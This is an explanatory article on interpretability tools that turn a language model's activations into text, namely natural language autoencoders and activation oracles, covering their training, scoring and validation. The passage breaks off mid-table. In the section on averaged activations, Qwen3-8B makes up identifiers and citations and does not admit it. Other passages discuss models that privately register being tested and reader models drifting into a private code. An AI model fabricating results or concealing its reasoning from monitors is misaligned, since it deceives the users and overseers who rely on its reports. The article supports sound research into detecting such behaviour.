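# Reading a language model's activations: written descriptions and question answering

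## Activations, and two ways to put them into words

Large language models turn input text into output text by computing with activations, which are long lists of numbers. An activation can carry information that never reaches the output, such as an estimate of who the user is or how likely the conversation is to be a test. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have tried to extract this information by training a second language model to take in the first model's activations and write about them. The first is called the target model and the second a reader model.

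There are two main families of reader model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An activation oracle (AO) answers questions that a researcher types in. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed AOs from LatentQA, the task of answering natural-language questions about activations, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt named in 2024. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that auditors commonly use NLAs to examine models before release.

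### From a prompt to an activation

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, made 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that play a guessing game. Each was trained to answer prompts such as "Give me a hint!" with hints about one secret word, without ever saying it. The version whose word is "moon" opened one game by calling itself "a solitary traveler in the night sky". Researchers call such a model a model organism, meaning one deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait so that they can check a method's results against it.

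Before anything else happens, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here they are roughly "Give", "me", "a", "hint" and the exclamation mark. Chat software also wraps the prompt in a few tokens of its own, including one that opens the assistant's turn. Each token then becomes a vector (a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Gemma 2 9B), and the vector passes through a stack of layers, 42 in this model. A layer reads the vectors at its own position and at earlier ones, computes something from them and adds the result:

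h<sub>ℓ</sub>(t) = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>(t) + u<sub>ℓ</sub>(t)

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub>(t) is the vector at token t after layer ℓ, and u<sub>ℓ</sub>(t) is what layer ℓ added. The running sum is called the residual stream. For reader models, an activation is the residual stream vector at one token after one layer. A four-word prompt with five tokens, run through 42 layers, gives 210 activations, or about 750,000 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then uses those scores to choose the next token.

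An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The activation at "Give" therefore can't depend on the later word "hint", although it may reflect the secret word, which training has built into the model's weights. Researchers often look at the token that opens the assistant's turn, because its activation can reflect the whole prompt and the reply has not begun. In secret-word versions of another model, Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at that token than anywhere else.

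The choice of layer also matters. For six of the secret words, including "moon", the same NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. So a reader model that fails on a snapshot from one layer might have succeeded on one from another layer.

### What older tools return

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer. This produces a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. When Cywiński and colleagues applied it to their "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the word never appeared in the hint.

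A linear probe is a simple classifier for one chosen property. Researchers collect activations with known labels (say, from true and false statements) and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high when the property is present. Picking a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate such scores by their AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC also works for scores that don't come from probes. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, had a language model read NLA descriptions and estimate how likely it was that a misleading hint had swayed the target model's answer, then used AUC to measure how well those estimates separated the swayed answers from the rest.

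A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, each f is that feature's strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The researcher gets a list of feature numbers and their strengths. For the "smile" model, feature 9936 in a dictionary of about 16,000 was strongly active across several tokens of a hint. To interpret that number, somebody has to work out which texts activate the feature. Before Cywiński and colleagues could score the SAE automatically, they had to match features to the secret words by hand, and for "dance" they found several candidates, none of them clearly the best.

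Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. A researcher adds a vector v to an activation h while the model runs, for instance as h → h + α‖h‖·v/‖v‖, where α sets the strength, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Adding a vector that supposedly represents a concept should move the text towards that concept, but this does not always work. Bazzani and Mossing built steering vectors for several dozen concepts and dropped the one for xylophones because it did not make the model talk about them.

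The usual argument for sentences, which both Blasi Núñez and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make, is that these reading tools can express an activation only in terms of a fixed inventory of vocabulary tokens, dictionary features or probe classes. On the "moon" model, a logit lens might return "moon", an SAE might return features for night skies and guessing games, and a probe might return "concealing: yes". None of them can return "the model is hinting at the moon and must not name it", because the relation between the parts is not in any inventory. Sentences could also save labour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of older tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret with care.

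One advantage of the fixed inventory, however, is that a probe or an SAE has few ways to introduce content that the activation lacks, since it does little more than multiply and add. A reader model can introduce such content more easily because it is a full language model, usually a copy of the target, with general knowledge and a strong tendency to write something plausible.

### One activation, read twice

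Suppose a researcher takes the activation from the "moon" model at the token that opens the assistant's turn, just after "Give me a hint!". The table shows the input to each kind of reader model and a possible output, invented for illustration.

| | Describing (NLA) | Questioning (AO) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The activation | The activation, plus "What is the secret word?" |
| Output (illustrative) | "Word-guessing game, playful riddle about to begin. Night-sky imagery, moon, lunar phases. Expects a first-person clue that avoids the word itself." | "The secret word is moon." |

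The describing half of an NLA gets the same written prompt for every activation. The prompt asks only for a few snippets of text about the vector and gives no clue to its subject. Training rewards descriptions from which a partner model can rebuild the activation. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder where the activation goes in, and the researcher's question. The oracle is trained on varied tasks with known answers.

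The oracle accepts any question, so the researcher could ask a different one about the same vector, such as whether the user is a child. The oracle would very likely answer, whether or not the activation contained information about age. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often answered even when confidence was low. The wording of the question can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that represent a conversation as a test without saying so in their output. Its experimenters asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then swapped the two options and asked again, to allow for a bias towards the last option.

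For this reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat unprompted text as stronger evidence than prompted text. If a description mentions the moon when nobody asked about it, the idea did not come from the researcher. A description can also reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about, which I think is the method's main attraction.

But a description is too short to include everything in an activation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to describe the difference between a secret-word model's activation and the original model's. In three of the four model families and sizes they tried, the token positions whose descriptions contained the secret word tended not to be the ones whose descriptions mentioned hints and secrets. They suggest that one dominant concept crowds the other out of a short text. If so, a concept's absence from a description is only weak evidence that the activation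 lacks it, and a researcher with a definite hypothesis may do better to ask an oracle about it.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call NLA output a "raw" translation of the activations, as opposed to an answer to a question. That captures the contrast, but "translation" is a generous word, because another French reader can check a translation from French, while nobody can read activations directly to check an NLA's output.

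### Where the words might come from

A correct answer may not tell us much about the target model. In text inversion, the reader model recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text, without using anything the target model worked out. For example, if a user writes in Portuguese and an oracle answers "Portuguese", the researcher could have learned the same thing from the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists text inversion among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

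Researchers would like to obtain privileged information, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) define in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* as information accessible from a model's internal states but not through its inputs and outputs. The secret word is a good test against text inversion because it has not appeared anywhere in the text at the start of the assistant's turn. However, Cywiński and colleagues found that a second language model could often guess the word from the hints alone, so it is not quite privileged by the strict definition.

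A confabulation is a specific claim in a reader model's output that the source does not support. In a real example from Bazzani and Mossing, the source text announces a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The NLA's description got the Korean language event right but placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration of the method, carries a warning that explanations can be incorrect.

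### The missing ground truth

Anyone can catch the Cornell error by reading the source. But reader models are interesting for their claims about what the target model represents, and there is no source to check those against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they lack ground truth for the information in an activation, except in special settings where they can anticipate some of it.

It is unclear even what such a list would include. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic's researchers imagine a model that represents various facts about a user but has not combined them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on user demographics might make that inference itself. Its answer, "Irish", would be true of the user and supported by the activation, but it would be false as a report of what the target model had inferred.

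Good training scores do not establish that a description or an answer is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that when a partner model rebuilds an activation from a description, this shows that the text was sufficient to identify the activation, but not that it described the activation correctly. An oracle's training has a related gap, because the answers it is trained to match come from cases where researchers already know something about the activation's source, such as the instructions the target model had received.

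Model organisms are of limited help. The researchers know that the "moon" model encodes the word somewhere, but not whether the activation at a given token and layer contains it. When a reader model misses the word, it may have failed to read it, or the word may not be in that activation.

Validation is therefore always indirect. Researchers can reason about what each training objective rewards, or plant a secret in a model and check whether the outputs reveal it. They can remove the activation and check whether the answer stays the same, which tests where the answer came from. They also count false claims about the source text, hoping the error rate helps them judge the claims they cannot check, and test whether an output predicts what the target model does next. In audits of production models, they look for independent confirmation, for instance in the training data. Later sections cover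 each kind of evidence, and each can fail in a way that the others may not reveal.

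## How models are trained to describe activations

### Labels for neurons and features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short label, such as "days of the week", for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number for each token, so it is much smaller than a whole activation. GPT-4 received only passages of text with the neuron's value at each token, and wrote down what the neuron seemed to respond to, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*.

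To score a label, the researchers gave GPT-4 the label and some passages and had it predict the neuron's value at every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and humans still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

Even labels with high scores were often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8, treating each as a prediction that the neuron would respond to everything the label covered and nothing else. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered half of the phrases the neurons responded to. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday"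 in one test sentence but responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

GPT-4 was scored on only ten passages per neuron, five containing the neuron's strongest responses and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but this can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the passages. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.05%. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this kind of labelling, describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, so it penalises overly broad labels only lightly.

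Huang and colleagues also checked whether the labelled neurons affected the model's behaviour. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replaced some neurons' values with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. A label can therefore describe when a neuron is active without describing anything the model uses it for. Descriptions of whole activations can have the same problem.

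Researchers later moved from labeling neurons to labeling the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE can have millions of features, far too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open pipeline that labels and scores them, along with five new scoring methods. The labels are still added after the SAE is trained. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards an SAE only for reconstructing activations from a few directions, whether or not people can interpret those directions.

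More recent work labels features without using the passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write a label from the feature's direction alone, which software injects into the model as it reads a fixed prompt. This is close to how an NLA works, and in an informal experiment Lin and Chanin found that an unmodified NLA could produce passable labels for some SAE features. But an NLA describes the activation from one token in one text, whereas a feature's direction is the same whatever the target model is reading.

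### From an activation to a description

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a small code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is a few paragraphs of English. As Anthropic explains it, the method uses three copies of the same language model. The target stays frozen, the activation verbalizer (AV) turns the target's activation into text, and the activation reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar design, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles.

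Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a newline. They took the activation at the newline, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescaled it to length 1.

A language model normally looks up an embedding for each token, the vector that goes into the first layer, so it has no built-in way to accept an activation as input. The AV's prompt therefore contains a special placeholder token, and software replaces that token's embedding with the activation. The rest of the prompt tells the model to act as a careful AI researcher and describe the vector in four or five snippets of text. The AV writes its description by sampling one token at a time, so it can describe the same activation differently on another run.

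Before inserting the activation, the software multiplies it by a constant α. The choice of α matters quite a bit to how well the AV works. The best values are large, often far larger than the length of an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the AV's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can already use activations from that depth, although they have not studied this carefully. As a rule of thumb, they set α near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the target layer.

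For the newline in the couplet, the AV wrote the five snippets excerpted below.

| Excerpt from the description | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|
| "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern", probably about a rabbit | It is a couplet, and no rabbit has appeared yet |
| "Informal, playful poetry collection format", with a "Foolish poetry!" header | There is no such header |
| "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics", including "Wearing my white jacket" | There is no jacket |
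| "Recognizable joke template", perhaps ending "Because he was a rabbit" | The second line is still to come |
| "Final token 'rabbit' followed by newline" | The line ends with "grab it," |

Opus 4.6 finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so the description contained the rhyme before the model had written it. Researchers hope to get this kind of result from an NLA. This example is not conclusive on its own, because most people would also think of a rabbit if given a carrot and asked to rhyme with "grab it". The description also contains a lot of invented detail, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and repeated ideas instead of trusting individual claims.

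### Rebuilding the activation

The AR receives only the description. It is a copy of the target model with every layer after the target layer removed, since its job is to produce a vector from that layer. Its prompt presents the description as a text to be summarised and then opens a tag where the summary would begin. The software takes the AR's activation at the last token of this prompt, a, and applies an affine map, which means multiplying by a learned matrix W and adding a learned vector b:

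ĥ = Wa + b

The result ĥ is the AR's estimate of the original activation h. Šekrst and Geld explain that the extra affine map is necessary because a and h lie in different regions of the same space. The vector a comes from a model that has just processed a description inside a fixed prompt, while h comes from a model partway through the original text. The map carries the first region onto the second.

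Training aims to make the squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible on average:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The average E runs over many activations and over the descriptions that the AV might write for each. To report how well an NLA is doing, researchers usually convert this error into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so the bottom of the fraction is the error from ignoring every description and always guessing the mean. Suppose there were only two activations, each with two numbers, and their mean was (0.5, 0.5).

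| Activation h | Rebuilt as ĥ | Error, ‖h − ĥ‖² | Error from guessing the mean, ‖h − h̄‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, so the descriptions removed 70% of the error left by guessing the mean. Because the formula compares only vectors, the FVE doesn't measure what share of the statements in the descriptions were true.

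FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different target models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. But it did best on four of the five tests in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions contained information they expected the activations to hold.

### The warm start

Training two plain copies of the target model did not work well. The AV wrote nonsense because it had never been given a mid-layer activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both the AV and the AR on an easier task. They cut off passages of text at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They then trained the AV to produce the summary from the activation, and the AR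 to produce the activation from the summary.

For these summaries, Claude's instructions were to list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words, and to finish with the role of the final token. In one example, a passage about a purge at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary begins with the need to complete the dynasty's name, Joseon, then describes the formal style of a historical chronicle and the cabinet meeting that should come next.

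Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they wanted the AV's starting point to resemble its eventual task. After the warm start, FVE is typically around 0.3 to 0.4. But Claude never had access to the activations, so at this stage the AV has learned to take an activation from a passage and write what Claude would guess about that passage.

This could bias the descriptions in ways that later training does not undo. The general style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs under topic headings, certainly lasts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that there will be other biases they don't know about. They tried to limit these by using mostly text like that in pretraining data, such as web pages, which have no AI assistant whose thoughts Claude might imagine. Chat transcripts were only about 5% of the mix for the Claude NLAs.

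*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested the problem directly by altering the Claude summaries used to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one NLA, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. After the warm start, the AV reliably repeated the sentence, but the next stage of training removed it completely within 100 iterations, about 12% of that stage. The experimenters then had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its summaries, which should have been harder to remove. By iteration 200, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city.

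The experimenters also told Claude to write false summaries, consisting of nonsense related to each passage, and trained another NLA on them. They had Claude Opus 4.8 check the claims in both NLAs' descriptions against the source text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
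| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from nonsense eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as the other one, though it was still writing nonsense. The remarks about Carthage probably disappeared because they took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens without helping the AR. A false statement can help the AR if it varies with the text in some regular way. The false summaries also nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

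The experiment used a single small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model, and even the ordinary NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6. Still, the result suggests which biases to worry about. Training should remove a stray opinion that Claude adds to every description, but it may well keep a consistent misjudgement of how a language model interprets a certain kind of text, because that misjudgement helps identify the text.

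### Reinforcement learning

After the warm start, the two halves train together directly on the reconstruction error. The AR learns by ordinary regression. It produces ĥ from a description, and training adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h.

The AV is harder to train, because it chooses its words by sampling and there is no smooth path for the error to travel back through those choices. Instead it learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher when the AR's error is lower:

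r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

For their NLAs on open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The AV writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the AR tries to rebuild the activation from each. The algorithm then compares each description's reward with those of the others in its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

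Training makes that description more likely if A<sub>i</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their relative scores are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the AV becomes more likely to produce the description with the smallest error and less likely to produce the one with the largest. Because scores are relative to the group, descriptions don't score higher just because their activation is easy to rebuild. In the Qwen3-8B experiments by Bazzani and Mossing, training ran for 500 iterations, each using 256 activations with eight descriptions per activation.

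The AV and AR are both updated at every step, and the AV's reward depends on what the AR can currently use. They could in principle settle on a private code, because the reconstruction error doesn't require the descriptions to be in English. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages this. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the AV's current probabilities for each next token with those it had just after the warm start, and training in effect maximises

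r − β · KL(current AV ‖ warm-started AV)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing used 0.01. The AV can still learn to write things that the warm-started version would not have, but they have to improve the reconstruction enough to be worth it. The penalty also ties the AV to whatever habits it picked up from Claude's summaries, good or bad.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a logarithm to the reward to cope with a few unusually long activation vectors. They later rescaled every activation to the same length, so the logarithm was no longer needed for this. In informal tests, dropping the logarithm slowed training but gave noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

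Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The one for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during reinforcement learning. Another NLA they released, for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, has an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, according to its Hugging Face page, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

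A higher FVE does not always make an NLA more useful. All of the tests that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved sharply in the first 100 iterations, but some then levelled off or got worse. Two declined even though the reconstruction reward was still improving. One checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and the other whether they revealed when a book excerpt was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information does little to help the AR, so the AV replaces it with details that help more. The writing also gets worse with training, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for their Claude NLAs.

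### More layers and earlier tokens

An NLA of the original kind reads one layer at one token, so it can miss information that the target model holds elsewhere. The secret words, for example, were easier to recover from early layers. When Bazzani and Mossing steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept at layer 12, their baseline NLA likewise mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the one it was trained on.

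A multilayer NLA described in November 2026 reads 28 layers at once. Its AV receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the chosen token, each in its own slot in the prompt. The AR still rebuilds only the activation from layer 24, because training it to rebuild other layers as well brought no clear benefit. The multilayer NLA was better than the baseline at noticing concepts added at early layers and at recovering the secret words stored there. On the other tests it did about as well as the baseline or somewhat better.

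The AV can read all 28 layers, but it is rewarded only for helping to reproduce layer 24. It may therefore leave out something interesting at layer 10 that has no bearing on layer 24, as Bazzani and Mossing themselves point out.

They also gave the AV information from earlier tokens, using a method called attention pooling. It compares the current activation h(t) with a transformed version of each earlier one, k<sub>s</sub> = W<sub>K</sub>h(s), and takes a weighted sum:

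z(t) = Σ<sub>s&lt;t</sub> w<sub>s</sub> · W<sub>V</sub>h(s), where w = softmax(τ · cos(h(t), k<sub>s</sub>))

The activations all come from layer 24. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The softmax turns these similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. The matrices W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub> and the number τ are learned alongside the AV. A larger τ concentrates the weight on the best matches. For example, with τ = 5 and similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for three earlier tokens, the best match gets about 96% of the weight. The pooled vector z(t) goes into a 29th slot.

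Attention pooling helped identify the historical period of book excerpts but made little difference to the other tests. That seems reasonable, since the clues to a passage's date are likely to be scattered through it.

A simpler approach is to give the AV several neighbouring activations directly. Bazzani and Mossing tried this with 12 consecutive tokens and got a similar improvement on historical period, but the descriptions started copying the source. The longest passage a description shared with the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Copying is an effective way to earn the reward. An AR that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, instead of a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached about 0.8. Bazzani and Mossing did not find that copying lowered their test scores, but quotations give no new information to a researcher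 who already has the transcript.

The final recipe uses attention pooling to combine the 28 layers and adds a short phase of training that rewards accurate claims. It beat the baseline on most tests. Scores barely changed on two tests, guessing a blogger's age and telling whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. The activations may contain little information about either.

### Averaging over long passages

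An NLA writes a whole description for every activation it reads, which makes it too expensive to run on each token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing looked at whether it could read an average instead. They rescaled each activation in a window of w tokens to length 1 and took the mean:

h̄<sup>(w)</sup>(t) = (1/w) · Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>w−1</sup> h(t−i) / ‖h(t−i)‖

If activations are averaged over windows of w = 64 tokens, a transcript of 6,400 tokens would need only 100 descriptions. But averaging can lose the information the researcher is looking for. With secret words, the NLA recovered the word less often as the window got wider.

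A test of fabrication partly showed the opposite. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 office-style tasks in which Qwen3-8B had to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status, but could not because a tool was broken and the necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up the missing value across 24 attempts and did not admit it. They averaged the activations in a window centred near the end of the made-up value and had the NLA write 48 descriptions of the result. Claude Opus scored each description from 0 to 10 for whether it indicated a fabrication, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. Some descriptions included quite direct phrases, such as "mock license records".

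Here wider windows worked better, until the window extended beyond the fabricated passage. After that, performance fell steadily.

The difference comes from how widely the information is spread. The secret word appears in the NLA's descriptions mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, whereas the fabrication is about equally likely to appear at any token in the made-up passage. If every activation also contains unrelated material that varies at random from token to token, averaging 16 activations shrinks that material to about a quarter of its size, because random variation falls with the square root of the number averaged. A signal present at only one of the 16 tokens shrinks to a sixteenth, which makes it four times weaker relative to the unrelated material, while a signal present at all 16 keeps its size and becomes four times stronger. Real activations at neighbouring tokens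 have a lot in common, so the actual effect will be smaller but should go in the same direction.

In the fabrication test, the judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication. But the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA. A phrase like "mock license records" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that Qwen represented its own answer as false, or only that the answer looked like the placeholder data programmers use in software tests.

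Since ordinary NLAs are never trained on averaged activations, Bazzani and Mossing also trained a multiscale version that is, using the same 28 layers. Three-quarters of its training examples use a single token, and the rest use averages over windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. With wide windows, it was better than the multilayer NLA at recovering secret words and at detecting concepts added by steering. On single tokens the two mostly performed similarly, except that the multiscale version was again better at recovering secret words, which Bazzani and Mossing could not explain.

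## How models are trained to answer questions about activations

### Questioning without training

The first methods for questioning an activation required no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) copied an activation from one run of a language model into another. Suppose the model has read a sentence about France, and a researcher wants to know whether the model can name the country's capital from the activation at "France". The researcher runs the model again on the prompt "The capital of X is", replaces the activation at X with the one from "France" partway through the run, and sees which word the model predicts next. The logit lens is a special case in which the copied activation goes straight to the final layer.

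Other prompts produce longer text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one to follow a model as it processed the last token of "Alexander the Great". Activations from the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, slightly later ones produced text about the Great Depression, and layers after that produced text about Alexander. The method used no labelled data, but it beat linear probes on six of twelve tests of facts and common sense and roughly matched them on five others.

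However, a correct answer doesn't show that the activation contained it. If the model outputs "Paris", the activation may have contained only "France", and the second run may have supplied the capital from the model's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the paste can add information. They can guarantee only that no other information comes from the original prompt.

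In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used the same idea to get whole sentences. Their prompt has five placeholders where a user's message would go and starts the reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At an early layer, they replaced the activation at each placeholder with the one they wanted to read, then let Llama 2 70B finish the reply.

The model often kept writing well past whatever the activation contained. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might hold that whole thought, or only the mountain's name. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each word t<sub>i</sub> a relevancy score:

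score(t<sub>i</sub>) = P(t<sub>i</sub> | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(t<sub>i</sub> | prompt, earlier words)

If "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and almost 0 without it, its score is about 0.60. After "a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.88 without it, for a score of 0.02, so the activation had little effect on that word. A high score means that the activation affected the choice of word, but it doesn't show that the word describes the activation correctly.

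Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text-based games, where they prompted the model to choose between two possible states of an object. It chose correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples performed similarly.

Untrained questioning is unreliable because a model does not normally receive one of its own middle-layer activations near the start of a run. The activation verbalizer of an NLA has the same problem before its warm start. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that untrained questioning sometimes produces explanations that sound sensible but are entirely made up. Its remedy is an adapter of only a few thousand numbers that feeds vectors back into the same model and is trained on vectors with known descriptions. A more thorough remedy is to train the reader model itself.

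### LatentQA

Training a reader model to answer questions requires questions with known answers. In *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got these by giving the target model an instruction and then asking the reader model about it. In one example, the prompt is "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and the target model replies "It be blue, matey". The reader model is asked "How will the assistant speak?" and the correct answer is "Like a pirate".

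The reader model, which they call a decoder, starts as a copy of the target. Software takes activations from layer 15 of the target, puts them in at the decoder's first layer, and adds the question as ordinary text. Training then makes the known answer more likely, one token at a time, by minimising

L = −Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(a<sub>i</sub> | activations, question, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>i−1</sub>)

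where a<sub>i</sub> is the answer's i-th token. This is the same loss that developers use to fine-tune a chatbot on sample replies. No part of it compares the answer with the activation, so the quality of the decoder depends on the quality of the questions and answers.

If the decoder received the activations at "Imagine you are a pirate", it could simply recover the word "pirate", so Pan and colleagues often gave it only the activations at "What color is the sky?". Those later activations can still carry the instruction, because each layer of the target uses information from earlier tokens. In early experiments without such measures, the decoder often failed to generalise.

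OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, dialogues, questions and answers. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 in which the target adopts a goal, 3,359 in which it adopts a persona, and 8,703 in which it receives some information. Target models don't always follow instructions to imagine being someone, so Pan and colleagues worded the instructions more forcefully and had a more capable model write the dialogues. But an answer such as "like a pirate" then describes what the instruction asked for, which the target's activations may reflect only weakly.

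The decoder did well at identifying personas absent from its training data. In the harder version of the test, Llama 3 8B pretended to be one of 25 scientists while answering ordinary requests. The decoder received activations from the user's messages and had to name the assistant's most famous discovery, and GPT-4 matched its answers to a name on the list. The decoder beat SelfIE by 77.3 percentage points and GPT-4 by 18.7, although GPT-4 could read the whole dialogue. For instance, when the assistant hinted at codebreaking, the text fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, but the decoder correctly identified Shannon. Accuracy rose with model size, from 12% with a 1B-parameter target and decoder to 88% with 3B and 92% with 8B.

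In a second test, the model received the activations of a phrase, such as the name of a country or an athlete, and had to state a related fact.

| Question about | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
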